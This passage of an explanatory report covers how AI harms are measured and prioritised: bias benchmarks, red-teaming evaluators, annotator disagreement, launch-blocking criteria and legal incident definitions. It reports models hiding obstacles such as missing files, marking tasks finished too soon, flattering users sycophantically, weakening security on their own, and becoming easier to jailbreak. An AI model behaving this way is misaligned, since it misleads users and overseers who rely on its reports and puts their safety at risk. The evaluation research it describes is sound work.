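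Wallach and colleagues also criticise both benchmarks for giving a general definition of a stereotype without explaining how to recognise one in a sentence. The crowdworkers who helped build them, people paid online for small tasks, had to rely on their own ideas, which could conflict. For example, they might disagree about whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype.

Given the invented pair "The Italian grandmother made pasta" and "The Korean grandmother made pasta", one crowdworker might call the Italian version a stereotype, while another might call it an ordinary remark about cooking. If the pair goes into the benchmark, a model that assigns a higher probability to the Italian version is penalized as much as a model that assigns a higher probability to a sentence calling immigrants thieves. If the model's developer then halves its score, nobody can tell from the score whether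 the model has stopped insulting immigrants or only associates Italians with pasta less strongly.

### Eight evaluators and the same replies

Red teaming researchers test whether a model can be led to produce harmful output, so they need a rule for deciding when it has done so. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left it to the judging model to decide what was harmful, and 23 gave no definition. Some papers did more than one of these.

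Borrowing a definition can be reasonable, since results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same one. But these papers borrowed from many sources, and often left the definition inside a program or a prompt, where readers would not see it.

To find out how much the choice of evaluator matters, Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators from those papers on the same 1,040 replies. The replies were to requests for harmful material and came from two older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The first author also read every reply and labelled 48 of them harmful under a written rule.

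The simplest evaluator searched each reply for 37 refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and counted the reply as harmful if none appeared. Three others were classifiers built for safety testing or moderation. The remaining four used the language model GPT-4o with different instructions, some of which stated criteria for harm.

| Evaluator | Replies it called harmful | Missed, out of the annotator's 48 | Added to the annotator's 48 |
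|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 68 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, rating from 1 to 5, no criteria | 48 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 50 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, rating from 0 to 10, with criteria | 65 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 47 | 9 | 8 |

Of the same 520 replies from Llama-3, the HarmBench classifier flagged 10 as harmful (1.9%, the lowest share) and OpenAI Moderation flagged 40 (7.7%, the highest). Matching totals can also hide disagreement about individual replies. GPT-4o, using a scale from 1 to 5, and the annotator each called 48 replies harmful, but only 32 of these were the same replies.

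Simple agreement hides much of this, because most replies were easy to judge. All eight evaluators rejected 918 of them and accepted 10. The other 112, on which they split, included 39 of the annotator's 48. Wan and colleagues therefore used Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

OpenAI Moderation and the annotator gave the same answer for 960 replies, or 92.3%. Each answered "not harmful" about 95% of the time, and random guesses at those rates would agree on 90.3% of replies. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.923 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903), or about 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-4o, when given a yes-or-no question and stated criteria, came closest to the annotator, with a kappa of 0.81.

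The cut-off also affected the result. Wan and colleagues got 4.6% when they counted every rating of 3 or more on the scale from 1 to 5, but 1.3% from the same ratings when they counted only the top one, as some researchers do. Moving the cut-off on the scale from 0 to 10 made little difference, because nearly all of those ratings were close to one end or the other. Readers need to know both the cut-off and how the ratings cluster to interpret the percentage.

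The choice of evaluator can change which model looks safer. The annotator found little difference, judging 4.2% of Llama-2's replies and 5.0% of Llama-3's harmful. Llama-2 looked worse according to the HarmBench classifier, by 4.4% to 1.9%, although that gap could be due to chance. Llama-3 looked worse according to OpenAI Moderation, by 7.7% to 3.5%. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama-3's fake news stories and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 of Llama-3's replies that the annotator considered harmless, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation was given only the replies, and refusals of such requests mention the weapons.

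That last mistake is a plain error, not a different view of harm. So are many of the results from a ninth program, which Wan and colleagues tried and then left out. It detects toxic language, which dangerous instructions need not contain, and it flagged three replies, none of them among the 48.

### Did the model comply, and could the reply hurt anyone?

Other disagreements arose because the evaluators measured different things. Wan and colleagues distinguish instruction compliance (whether the model did what the user asked) from harmful consequence (whether the output could cause harm). The list of refusal phrases is used only to check whether the model refused. Llama Guard 3 assesses whether the text is unsafe, and the HarmBench classifier assesses whether it is a clear instance of what the user requested.

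In one case, a user asked for fake news and Llama-3 produced an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o with yes-or-no criteria treated it as parody. The model had more or less complied, but the story seems unlikely to fool or harm anyone. A developer who wants the model to refuse all requests for fake news would still find the reply undesirable.

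The annotator's own rule combined the two questions according to how serious the request was. For weapons or hacking, a reply counted as harmful if it agreed and gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work. For fake news or insults, a reply counted only if it could plausibly cause harm, which excluded obvious jokes. In one example, the model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for a sauce, and the annotator marked this as a failure to comply.

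This rule is defensible because a mistake about a weapon would do more harm than a mistake about a joke, but it means that some of the 48 "harmful" replies could not have hurt anybody. Another annotator might have chosen a different threshold, and the labels depend on an annotator's knowledge as well as their values. Someone who programs can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of a country they know little about. Wan and colleagues therefore treat their labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

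They recommend that researchers state their criterion, check the evaluator against a small sample labelled by people, publish the cut-off and consider using a second evaluator. A second evaluator helps only if it has different weaknesses, and four of the eight evaluators here were the same model with different instructions. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure gives a false sense of security. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their tests of validity to language models used as judges.

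### Five annotators and one vote

If researchers check programs against people's labels, it matters whose labels they use. Annotators often disagree, and researchers usually keep the label most of them chose. In her dissertation, Blodgett objects that this erases the views of minorities. She argues that for many kinds of language no label is neutral, and the majority's label reflects only the majority's experience.

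The sentence "All lives matter" is inoffensive by itself. In the United States, however, people often say it in reply to "Black lives matter", and it then denies what Black people have experienced. Many of the people it dismisses understand it as hateful, but a dataset will reflect this only if most of its annotators agree with them.

Suppose five annotators read a sentence posted below a news story about a police shooting. The one Black annotator labels it hateful, and the four white annotators label it harmless. The majority label is "harmless", and a classifier trained on it gets no information about the objection. If the researchers also discard items with low agreement, as many do to improve dataset quality, they may remove the sentence altogether.

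Now suppose that 13% of a large pool of annotators are Black, that all of them find the sentence hateful and that nobody else does. The chance that at least three of five randomly chosen annotators label it hateful is

P = Σ C(5, k) × 0.13^k × 0.87^(5−k), for k = 3, 4 and 5

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of five. This comes to about 1.8%. So 13% of the pool objects, but fewer than 2% of such sentences get the label "hateful". Hiring more annotators makes matters worse. With 25 per sentence, the chance falls to a few in a million. More votes normally make a result more trustworthy, but here they only make it more certain that the larger group will win.

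### How much groups differ

People in the same demographic group often disagree about what is offensive. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied three datasets in which many people had judged whether the same texts were offensive. No single characteristic, such as gender or age, accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled a text. Pairs of annotators agreed on 63% to 71% of labels overall, and belonging to the same group raised this by at most 3.1 percentage points. Knowing an annotator's background therefore hardly helps to predict their answer.

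Differences between groups of annotators are easier to see in averages. If individual quirks have variance σ², their variance in the average of n people's ratings is σ²/n, so this noise is typically ten times smaller with 100 people than with one. Averaging does not shrink a real difference between groups in this way, so a difference that is invisible between two annotators can show up in a comparison of two hundred. Three or five labels per item are too few to reveal it for any one sentence.

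In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for harm in general. They asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 (completely benign) to 100. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. These and other personal traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27%.

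The ratings were also higher for requests that involved crime, self-harm or danger to children than for those that involved psychological or social harm. If a company built its severity scale from such ratings, it would probably place stereotyping and other representational harms near the bottom. That placement might be right, but ratings from people who are mostly not the targets of these harms are weak evidence for it.

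The disagreement is easier to see when researchers choose annotators by whether they belong to the group a text is about. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Any two sets of three people would disagree on some posts by chance, but these ratings differed by more than chance would explain.

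Suvarna and colleagues found that, overall, outsiders called posts about a group toxic more often than members of the group did. This "amplified harm" was especially common for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews, and was also high for posts about Black people. Outsiders overlooked insults, or "missed harm", more often for posts about Asians. Majority voting can therefore overrule a minority who say that a sentence hurts them, or who say that a sentence is fine, as with slurs that a community has reclaimed.

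Suvarna and colleagues asked annotators both inside and outside the group a post targeted whether the post would be toxic to that group. The outsiders had to guess at other people's reactions, which strengthens the case for listening to insiders. Existing moderation tools matched the insiders' labels only 63.6% of the time on average.

### Alternatives to the majority label

Anyone replacing the majority vote first needs to know why the annotators disagreed. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several causes. An annotator may have misunderstood the task, for example by rating a whole conversation instead of the chatbot's reply. The instructions may be vague, as when a ban on "offensive language" does not mention teachers who quote it. Or the annotators may hold different values. Better training will fix a misunderstanding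 and clearer wording will fix a vague rule, but neither will settle a difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that vague wording and differing values can be hard to tell apart, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

Some researchers try to identify the reasons for annotators' decisions using only their labels, because people's explanations of their own decisions are often unreliable. They fit a simple model to each annotator's past labels, which shows what that annotator tends to treat as unsafe. In tests with language models as annotators, the fitted models predicted more than 80% of labels correctly.

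When annotators disagree because their values differ, a researcher can publish all the votes instead of only the majority label. If one of five annotators found the post "All lives matter" hateful, the published votes record that objection, which the label "harmless" would omit. A platform still has to keep or remove the post, so someone must set a cut-off and decide whether one vote in five is enough. The advantage of publishing the votes is that the platform has to choose this cut-off openly.

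Training a classifier on all the votes may not help by itself. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three annotators each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they were split only between "offensive" and "hate speech", a distinction close to the one between undesirable and harmful. Annotators who disagreed often highlighted the same words as their reason, having read the post in the same way but set different thresholds for the labels.

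A classifier trained on majority labels got about 80% of the unanimous posts right and 58% of the disputed ones. A second classifier, trained on the share of votes for each label (a two-to-one split became 0.67 and 0.33), did no better. A third modelled 106 annotators separately and averaged their predicted answers. It did worse on the disputed posts, at 54.5%, but was much less confident when it was wrong, which could help a platform decide which posts to send to a human moderator.

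Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in how researchers collect labels and cannot be fixed later. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. They appear to count a classifier as right when it agrees with the majority label, but a classifier that faithfully represents minority views will sometimes disagree with the majority. They also used only three annotators, and a different three might have reversed many of the two-to-one votes.

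Two proposed changes are to use a graded scale and to recruit more annotators from the communities that the posts attack. A scale would record how bad each person thinks a post is, but it would still need a cut-off, as the ratings from 1 to 5 did. Giving more weight to affected groups changes the results directly. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, cites a finding that changing the make-up of a panel of annotators altered 14% of decisions about toxicity.

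Giving more weight to annotators from the targeted community also has drawbacks. Reading slurs and threats against one's own community all day is distressing, and the work often pays badly. Muhumuza and colleagues want such annotators to take part voluntarily and to receive fair pay and mental-health support. Somebody also has to decide who speaks for a community whose members disagree.

Experts can also serve as annotators. A sociolinguist can recognise a demeaning pattern that other readers miss, while members of the group know how it feels to be its target. Wallach and colleagues mention both, along with crowdworkers, who cost less but may need more training. The best choice depends on the concept. An expert can judge whether a sentence compares people to animals, since that is mostly a question about language, but the people it describes should judge whether it humiliates them.

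### Why practitioners leave published measures unused

Researchers have published many datasets, benchmarks and tools for measuring representational harm. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people, most of them at technology companies, whose job is to evaluate systems built on language models. All 12 had at some point decided against using a published measure, and no more than two of them used any one measure.

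Doubts about validity were a leading reason for participants' reluctance to use public benchmarks. One participant examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many items merely contained words for men or women. Another said that every public benchmark had a few rows that made no sense, which led the team to doubt the rest. Half of the participants were uneasy about using any public test because the answers may have been in a model's training data, in which case a good score would show only that the model had memorised them.

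Many measures were also too general. A company that sells a tool for offices wants to know what could go wrong at work, and a list of racial stereotypes from casual conversation may have little to do with that. All the participants had rejected measures for this kind of reason, and many had built their own. These private tests may fit the product better, but outsiders cannot check them.

Even a valid score can be hard to use. One participant said that after running a test, "you end up with a number" and have to work out at what point it becomes a problem. Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers publish the scores of known datasets for comparison and explain what a score of 0.3 means as opposed to 0.8. This would help people rank systems, but they would still have to make a normative judgment about how much stereotyping is acceptable.

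Practitioners hardly considered reliability in these decisions, although researchers have shown that many measures are sensitive to details that should not matter. Harvey and colleagues suspect that practitioners reject most measures as invalid or unsuitable before considering reliability.

Participants also faced legal and practical obstacles unrelated to a measure's quality. Contracts prevented one team from sending customers' data to an outside tool, licences ruled out some datasets, and some participants had no time to search for a measure that probably existed. Several said their employers gave them less reason to measure representational harms than other kinds, such as quality-of-service harms.

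Harvey and colleagues conducted the interviews in mid-2024. They sent unsolicited emails to 73 practitioners, which led to one interview. People who had struggled with public measures were probably more willing to talk, and Harvey and colleagues do not claim to show how common these problems are. But the participants' complaints match faults that researchers had already found in the benchmarks.

One participant's employer wanted a short list of cases that a system must pass before release, much as in ordinary software testing. The participant described them as "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything". A benchmark that gives one overall score for thousands of sentence pairs is little help in choosing such cases.

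## How does the label affect which failures developers fix?

A short list of cases that a system must pass before release divides its possible failures into two groups. Failures on the list are launch-blocking, so the developer has to fix them before the public can use the system. The developer only tracks other failures, which means measuring them and perhaps publishing the figures, but releasing the system anyway. A failure's group can depend on whether the developer sees it as a danger or as a matter of quality, tone or taste.

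### How a flattering chatbot passed its tests

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Four days later OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, endorsing users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published by OpenAI, explains how this happened. Companies have reasons to be selective about their own mistakes, but much of this account is unflattering to OpenAI.

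Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions they called "vibe checks". The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked the model's answers to high-stakes questions, such as ones about suicide or health. It measured hallucination and deception too, but mainly to track overall progress. Finally, it gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

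The blocking tests mostly covered cases where the user has bad intentions and the model should refuse to help. This left a gap for sycophancy, where the user might be lonely or angry and mean no harm, and the model makes things worse by being agreeable.

The update generally did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose its figures over these impressions and launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

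Part of the cause was how OpenAI had trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

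The release reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

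OpenAI already knew about sycophancy: its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, explicitly discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. But no pre-release test measured it, and nobody had told the hands-on testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. A tester who thinks a model sounds wrong may well have noticed something harmful, but a complaint about tone is easy to overrule when users are happy.

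OpenAI changed its description of the problem within a few days. In its first, shorter account, it described sycophancy largely as a personality fault. It said that flattering replies could be unsettling and cause distress, and it promised users more control, including a choice of personalities. In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI said that the behaviour went beyond causing discomfort and raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It also promised to change the criteria for blocking a launch.

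Under the new policy, OpenAI would formally treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good.

Neither account gives evidence that the update injured anyone. OpenAI withdrew it because of how the model behaved and what that behaviour might lead to. Most of the experiments on flattery that support this worry came later. Waiting for proof would have been a poor policy, because OpenAI could undo the release in a day, while some of the possible effects on users would have been much harder to undo.

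### Did behaviour problems become launch-blocking?

The clearest evidence comes from system cards, the safety testing reports that developers publish with new models. They show that OpenAI began to measure sycophancy and train against it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months after the promise, reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. The most recent GPT-4o model scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052, and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, the rate of sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

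The card also reports progress on hallucination and deception. One test gave models coding tasks with an obstacle they could not overcome, such as missing network access, and checked whether they admitted this. The reasoning model answered deceptively in 17% of cases, compared with 47% for its predecessor, o3.

Developers can measure a failure without letting it block a launch, however. The card's section on sycophancy does not specify a score that would have stopped the release. The card also reports that the fast model produced more threatening hateful content and more sexually exploitative content than GPT-4o in a demanding set of test conversations. Both differences were statistically significant. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual outputs and judged their severity to be low, and the company promised to follow up on both problems after the release.

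Those failures belong to traditional safety categories, so even there OpenAI does not treat every decline as a reason to hold back a release. A strict rule against any decline would have spared people these two, but it would have left them with the more sycophantic GPT-4o for longer.

Emotional reliance is a harder case for OpenAI to defend. In May 2025 the company admitted that it had not yet made its research on this part of its pre-release checks. It released GPT-5 in August, before it had built its two tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, applies both tests to the August version. The table shows how often each version's replies followed OpenAI's rules and how each version scored on a test of short factual questions.

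| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance: acceptable replies | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health: acceptable replies | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Factual questions: hallucination rate | 49% | 52% |

The first two rows make the August version look worse than it was in everyday use, because OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. The results still show that a large improvement was possible within two months. If the tests had existed in August, OpenAI would at least have had to decide whether 27% was good enough.

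The last row shows that the hallucination rate rose slightly in the October version, which OpenAI released even though it had promised to consider hallucination a blocking problem. This seems a reasonable trade, since a wrong answer to a trivia question matters less than encouraging someone's delusion. But it means that OpenAI does not stop a release for every increase in a "blocking" problem.

Later cards follow a similar pattern. In the card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that the fast version was easier than its predecessor to trick into giving forbidden answers. Some of the apparent errors were replies that the grading program had marked wrongly. The rest seemed to reflect a real decline in how the model handled some requests for illicit help, which OpenAI said it would investigate for future updates.

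By September 2026, OpenAI had a formal block for some behaviour. Its *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra mentions "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", where alignment means that a model acts as its developers and users intend. OpenAI lists this process among its protections for a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. The main concern is therefore that a capable model could do damage inside the company, which is a very different problem from the irritating or flattering personality that prompted the promise.

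The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI also disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour under a new framework for reporting misalignment. Some of OpenAI's systems had hidden errors. Disclosure lets outsiders judge a failure for themselves, but it does not prevent a release.

As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI has therefore only partly kept its promise. It built the missing tests, some of them late, and used the results in training. It has not published the scores at which a behaviour problem would stop a launch. System cards also describe only released models, so if a behaviour problem made OpenAI delay and retrain a model, the public might never hear about it.

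### The unmentioned obstacles of GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and both had a fault that sounds much like deception. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

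Suppose someone asks a model to add up a year's expenses, but the file for March is missing. A total for the other eleven months is useful if the model says that March is missing. If the model doesn't say so, the user may submit a false tax return.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. It also reported the fault openly in a section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) called "Blocker Deception", where "blocker" means an obstacle to the model's work. So OpenAI classed the fault as a kind of deception, which it had named as a blocking concern in 2025, and released the models with a partial remedy. The Codex instructions don't help people who use the models through other products, unless those products contain similar instructions.

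The new models were also less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and OpenAI handled this decline differently. It adjusted which high-risk requests both models refuse, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) says in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* partly solved the problem. This changed how the models themselves respond to malicious users, whereas the remedy OpenAI described for unreliable reports to ordinary users was specific to one product. The difference may reflect severity, since a successful jailbreak of a model with strong hacking skills could hurt many people. It also resembles the priorities of April 2025.

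Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that testers in early reviews complained of unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks marked as finished too soon, despite the models' impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had probably missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the experience could be better. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that there was more work to do on making the models "nice to work with", and that upcoming releases would prioritize this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes this statement and reports that most of the feedback was negative.

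"Nice to work with" is a phrase for describing undesirable output, and it suits a model that rambles much better than one that stops early. A user who reads that the model has stopped is annoyed and asks again, but a user who reads that the work is complete may rely on work that nobody did. Nobody has shown that the reviewers' complaints and the omissions in OpenAI's tests have the same cause, but a customer could easily report both in the same words. Whoever sorts the complaints then has to find out what the user read in the output before deciding how urgent each one is.

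### How to rank a nuisance against an injury

Developers have more faults than they can fix at once, so they need an order of priority as well as a list of blocking failures. The usual considerations are how likely a failure is to cause a loss, how severe the loss is, how many people it affects, whether anyone can reverse it, and how vulnerable those people are. A simple way to combine them is

score = N × p × w

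where N is the number of people who receive the faulty output, p is the chance that it causes the loss in question, and w is a weight for how bad that loss is. Reversibility and vulnerability usually affect the weight.

In an invented example, a chatbot sends 10 million replies in a month, each to a different person. Two million are padded, and each wastes two seconds of the reader's time. Another 20,000 contain an invented reference, and half of the people who receive one lose an hour looking for it. 400 replies give a dangerous dose of a medicine, and one in ten of these leads to an injury. The table shows scores for the three failures under two sets of weights.

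| Failure | Losses in the month | Score with weights 1, 5 and 25 | Score with weights 1, 100 and 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Invented reference | 10,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dangerous dose | 40 | 1,000 | 4,000,000 |

Padding ranks first by a wide margin and the dangerous dose ranks last with the smaller weights, but the dose ranks first with the larger ones. The chatbot and its users are the same in both columns, so developers could not decide which failure to fix first by counting the failures more carefully.

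The ranking of the two failures reverses when one injury counts for as much as 50,000 padded answers (2,000,000 padded answers divided by 40 injuries). At two seconds each, 50,000 padded answers waste about 28 hours. The developer must then decide whether an injury is worse than 28 hours of reading time spread over 50,000 people. Most people would say a serious injury is worse. Expressing the weights as reading time makes them easier to discuss than a bare figure of 100,000.

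Reversibility can change the order again. If all 40 patients recover fully within a week, the developer might lower the weight of an injury from 100,000 to 20,000. The dose then scores 800,000 and falls below the invented references. If the patients are frail and depend on the chatbot because they have no doctor nearby, the developer might triple the weight from 20,000 to 60,000, which raises the score to 2,400,000 and moves the dose back to first.

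A developer can easily count vulnerability twice. Frail patients are more likely to be injured by a wrong dose, and the figure of one in ten may already reflect this. A developer who also triples the weight needs a separate reason. For example, the same injury may do more damage to a frail person, or the developer may think that people who cannot protect themselves have a stronger claim to protection.

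The figures for rare failures are also the least certain. A tester who reads 1,000 of these replies at random can expect about 200 padded ones, but has only a 4% chance of seeing a dangerous dose. Users' ratings have the same weakness, and a patient who trusts a wrong dose may well give the reply a thumbs-up. To find out how often the chatbot gives wrong doses, a developer has to ask it many questions about medicines, and will do so only if someone has already decided that wrong doses matter.

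Some people would reject this calculation because it lets enough wasted seconds outweigh an injury. A launch-blocking rule avoids this because a system that fails it cannot be released, however much reading time it saves. But if the rule forbids every dangerous dose, and no system can guarantee that it will never give one, the developer can never release anything, even a system that gives far fewer wrong doses than the one people already use. A workable rule therefore needs a limit on how often a severe failure may occur, and choosing that limit raises the same question as choosing the weights.

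### What gets a score of zero

Translators have long had a scale that covers both nuisances and dangers. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), reviewers mark each error in a translation by severity. Users can set their own weights, and a common choice is the following.

| Severity | Weight | Typical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | The reviewer would have put it differently, but the translation is acceptable |
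| Minor | 1 | A flaw that hardly affects how people can use the text |
| Major | 5 | An error that seriously affects understanding or use |
| Critical | 25 | An error that makes the text unfit for its purpose or could cause serious harm |

With these weights, a patient leaflet with 25 clumsy phrases gets the same penalty as one with a single error that could poison someone. The total is mainly meant to show how good a translation is, and would be absurd as a measure of harm. Users of the scheme can also choose to fail a text for one critical error, whatever its total. They then treat critical errors like launch-blocking failures and other errors like tracked ones.

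*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different cutoff for computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate a computer for someone by clicking, typing and changing files. Its severity scale runs from 0 to 100, and behaviour that is merely inefficient or unexpected gets zero. An agent that takes forty steps over a five-step task would lose points on a quality scale, but on this one it scores the same as an agent that works perfectly.

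Jones and colleagues looked for cases where agents do damage without being asked to or attacked. In one example, a user wants an account with limited access to a computer. The agent sets it up, but also allows every account to log in remotely with a password, which makes the whole machine easier to break into. To find more cases, the researchers had a language model propose a plausible harm and a small, innocent change to the wording of an ordinary task. They then ran the agent, studied what it did and refined the wording. This produced harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku for up to 72.5% of the starting points they tried in one group of tasks. Because they were searching for failures, the figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

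Scoring inefficiency as zero makes sense in such an automated search, which could otherwise earn points by collecting many small annoyances and miss the open password setting. But the same scale would be a poor guide to everything a developer should fix, because even a billion wasted hours would score zero.

Jones and colleagues also exclude what they call general mistakes, such as when an agent understands that the user wants to keep a file but clicks "Delete" instead of "Save". They expect such slips to disappear as agents become more capable. They count only cases in which the agent works towards the harmful result, and they use its written reasoning as an imperfect sign of this. This division is sensible for researchers who want to study what greater capability will not solve. But the user loses the file whether or not the agent was working towards that result, and a company that set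 its priorities by this definition would overlook the loss.

### What company principles say about weighing harm

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company's Claude models should think and behave, lists considerations for Claude to weigh when a request could lead to harm. They include how probable the harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, and how many people it would affect, which match the factors for ranking failures. Other considerations are how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available, whether the people at risk have consented, and how directly Claude would be responsible.

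Those further considerations are better suited to deciding about a single request than to working through a list of faults to repair. Someone who asks about the risks of a dangerous sport has accepted some danger, but nobody consents to receiving a wrong dose. Judging what Claude's help adds means comparing it with what would happen otherwise, and that baseline is hard to choose. The constitution attaches no numbers to these considerations, so two careful readers could agree on every fact about a request and still disagree about the answer.

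Minimising harm is one of five values in the 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the values as a guide to judgement in situations that instructions do not cover. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, followed in the list by minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The boundaries resemble launch-blocking rules because they hold regardless of what a user prefers, while foreseeable consequences have to be weighed against other things, much as in a ranking.

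Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the absolute prohibitions unchanged. However, users can now override the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, because it moved from root level to user level. This may make little practical difference, and there is a case for letting people accept side effects that fall only on themselves. The case is weaker when the side effects fall on someone else, such as a colleague whose files an agent changes.

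OpenAI also retired much of its style guidance, including passages that told models to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz objects that these are more than stylistic preferences. He may be wrong about how much they affect a model's behaviour, but the label "style" deserves some suspicion because, in April 2025, some testers of a harmful update were worried about its tone and style.

### Legal thresholds

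Legal definitions set a threshold of their own, which determines when a failure becomes an official matter. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
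- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents. These duties apply after something has gone wrong. They give a company a reason to look hardest for faults that could lead to such an incident, but they do not specify which faults it must fix before a release.

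Three of the four results require serious damage, but the one about fundamental rights does not use the word "serious". This matters for people who are wronged without being left worse off, such as the applicant who did not want the job but was rejected by a hiring algorithm because of his group. The company may have broken the law against discrimination, and under the Act's wording that could be enough.

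The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published broader definitions in 2024. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms include injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Most of these harms count even if they are not serious. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

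The dangerous heart-medicine dose that pharmacists found while testing OpenEvidence fits the OECD's definition of a hazard because no patient received it. It is not a serious incident under the AI Act, which requires actual harm. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal also included incidents that might have led to serious harm, but the final text leaves them out. The man with bromide poisoning suffered serious harm to his health by any ordinary standard. Whether ChatGPT's advice "indirectly" led to it depends on what the advice was and how far he relied on it.

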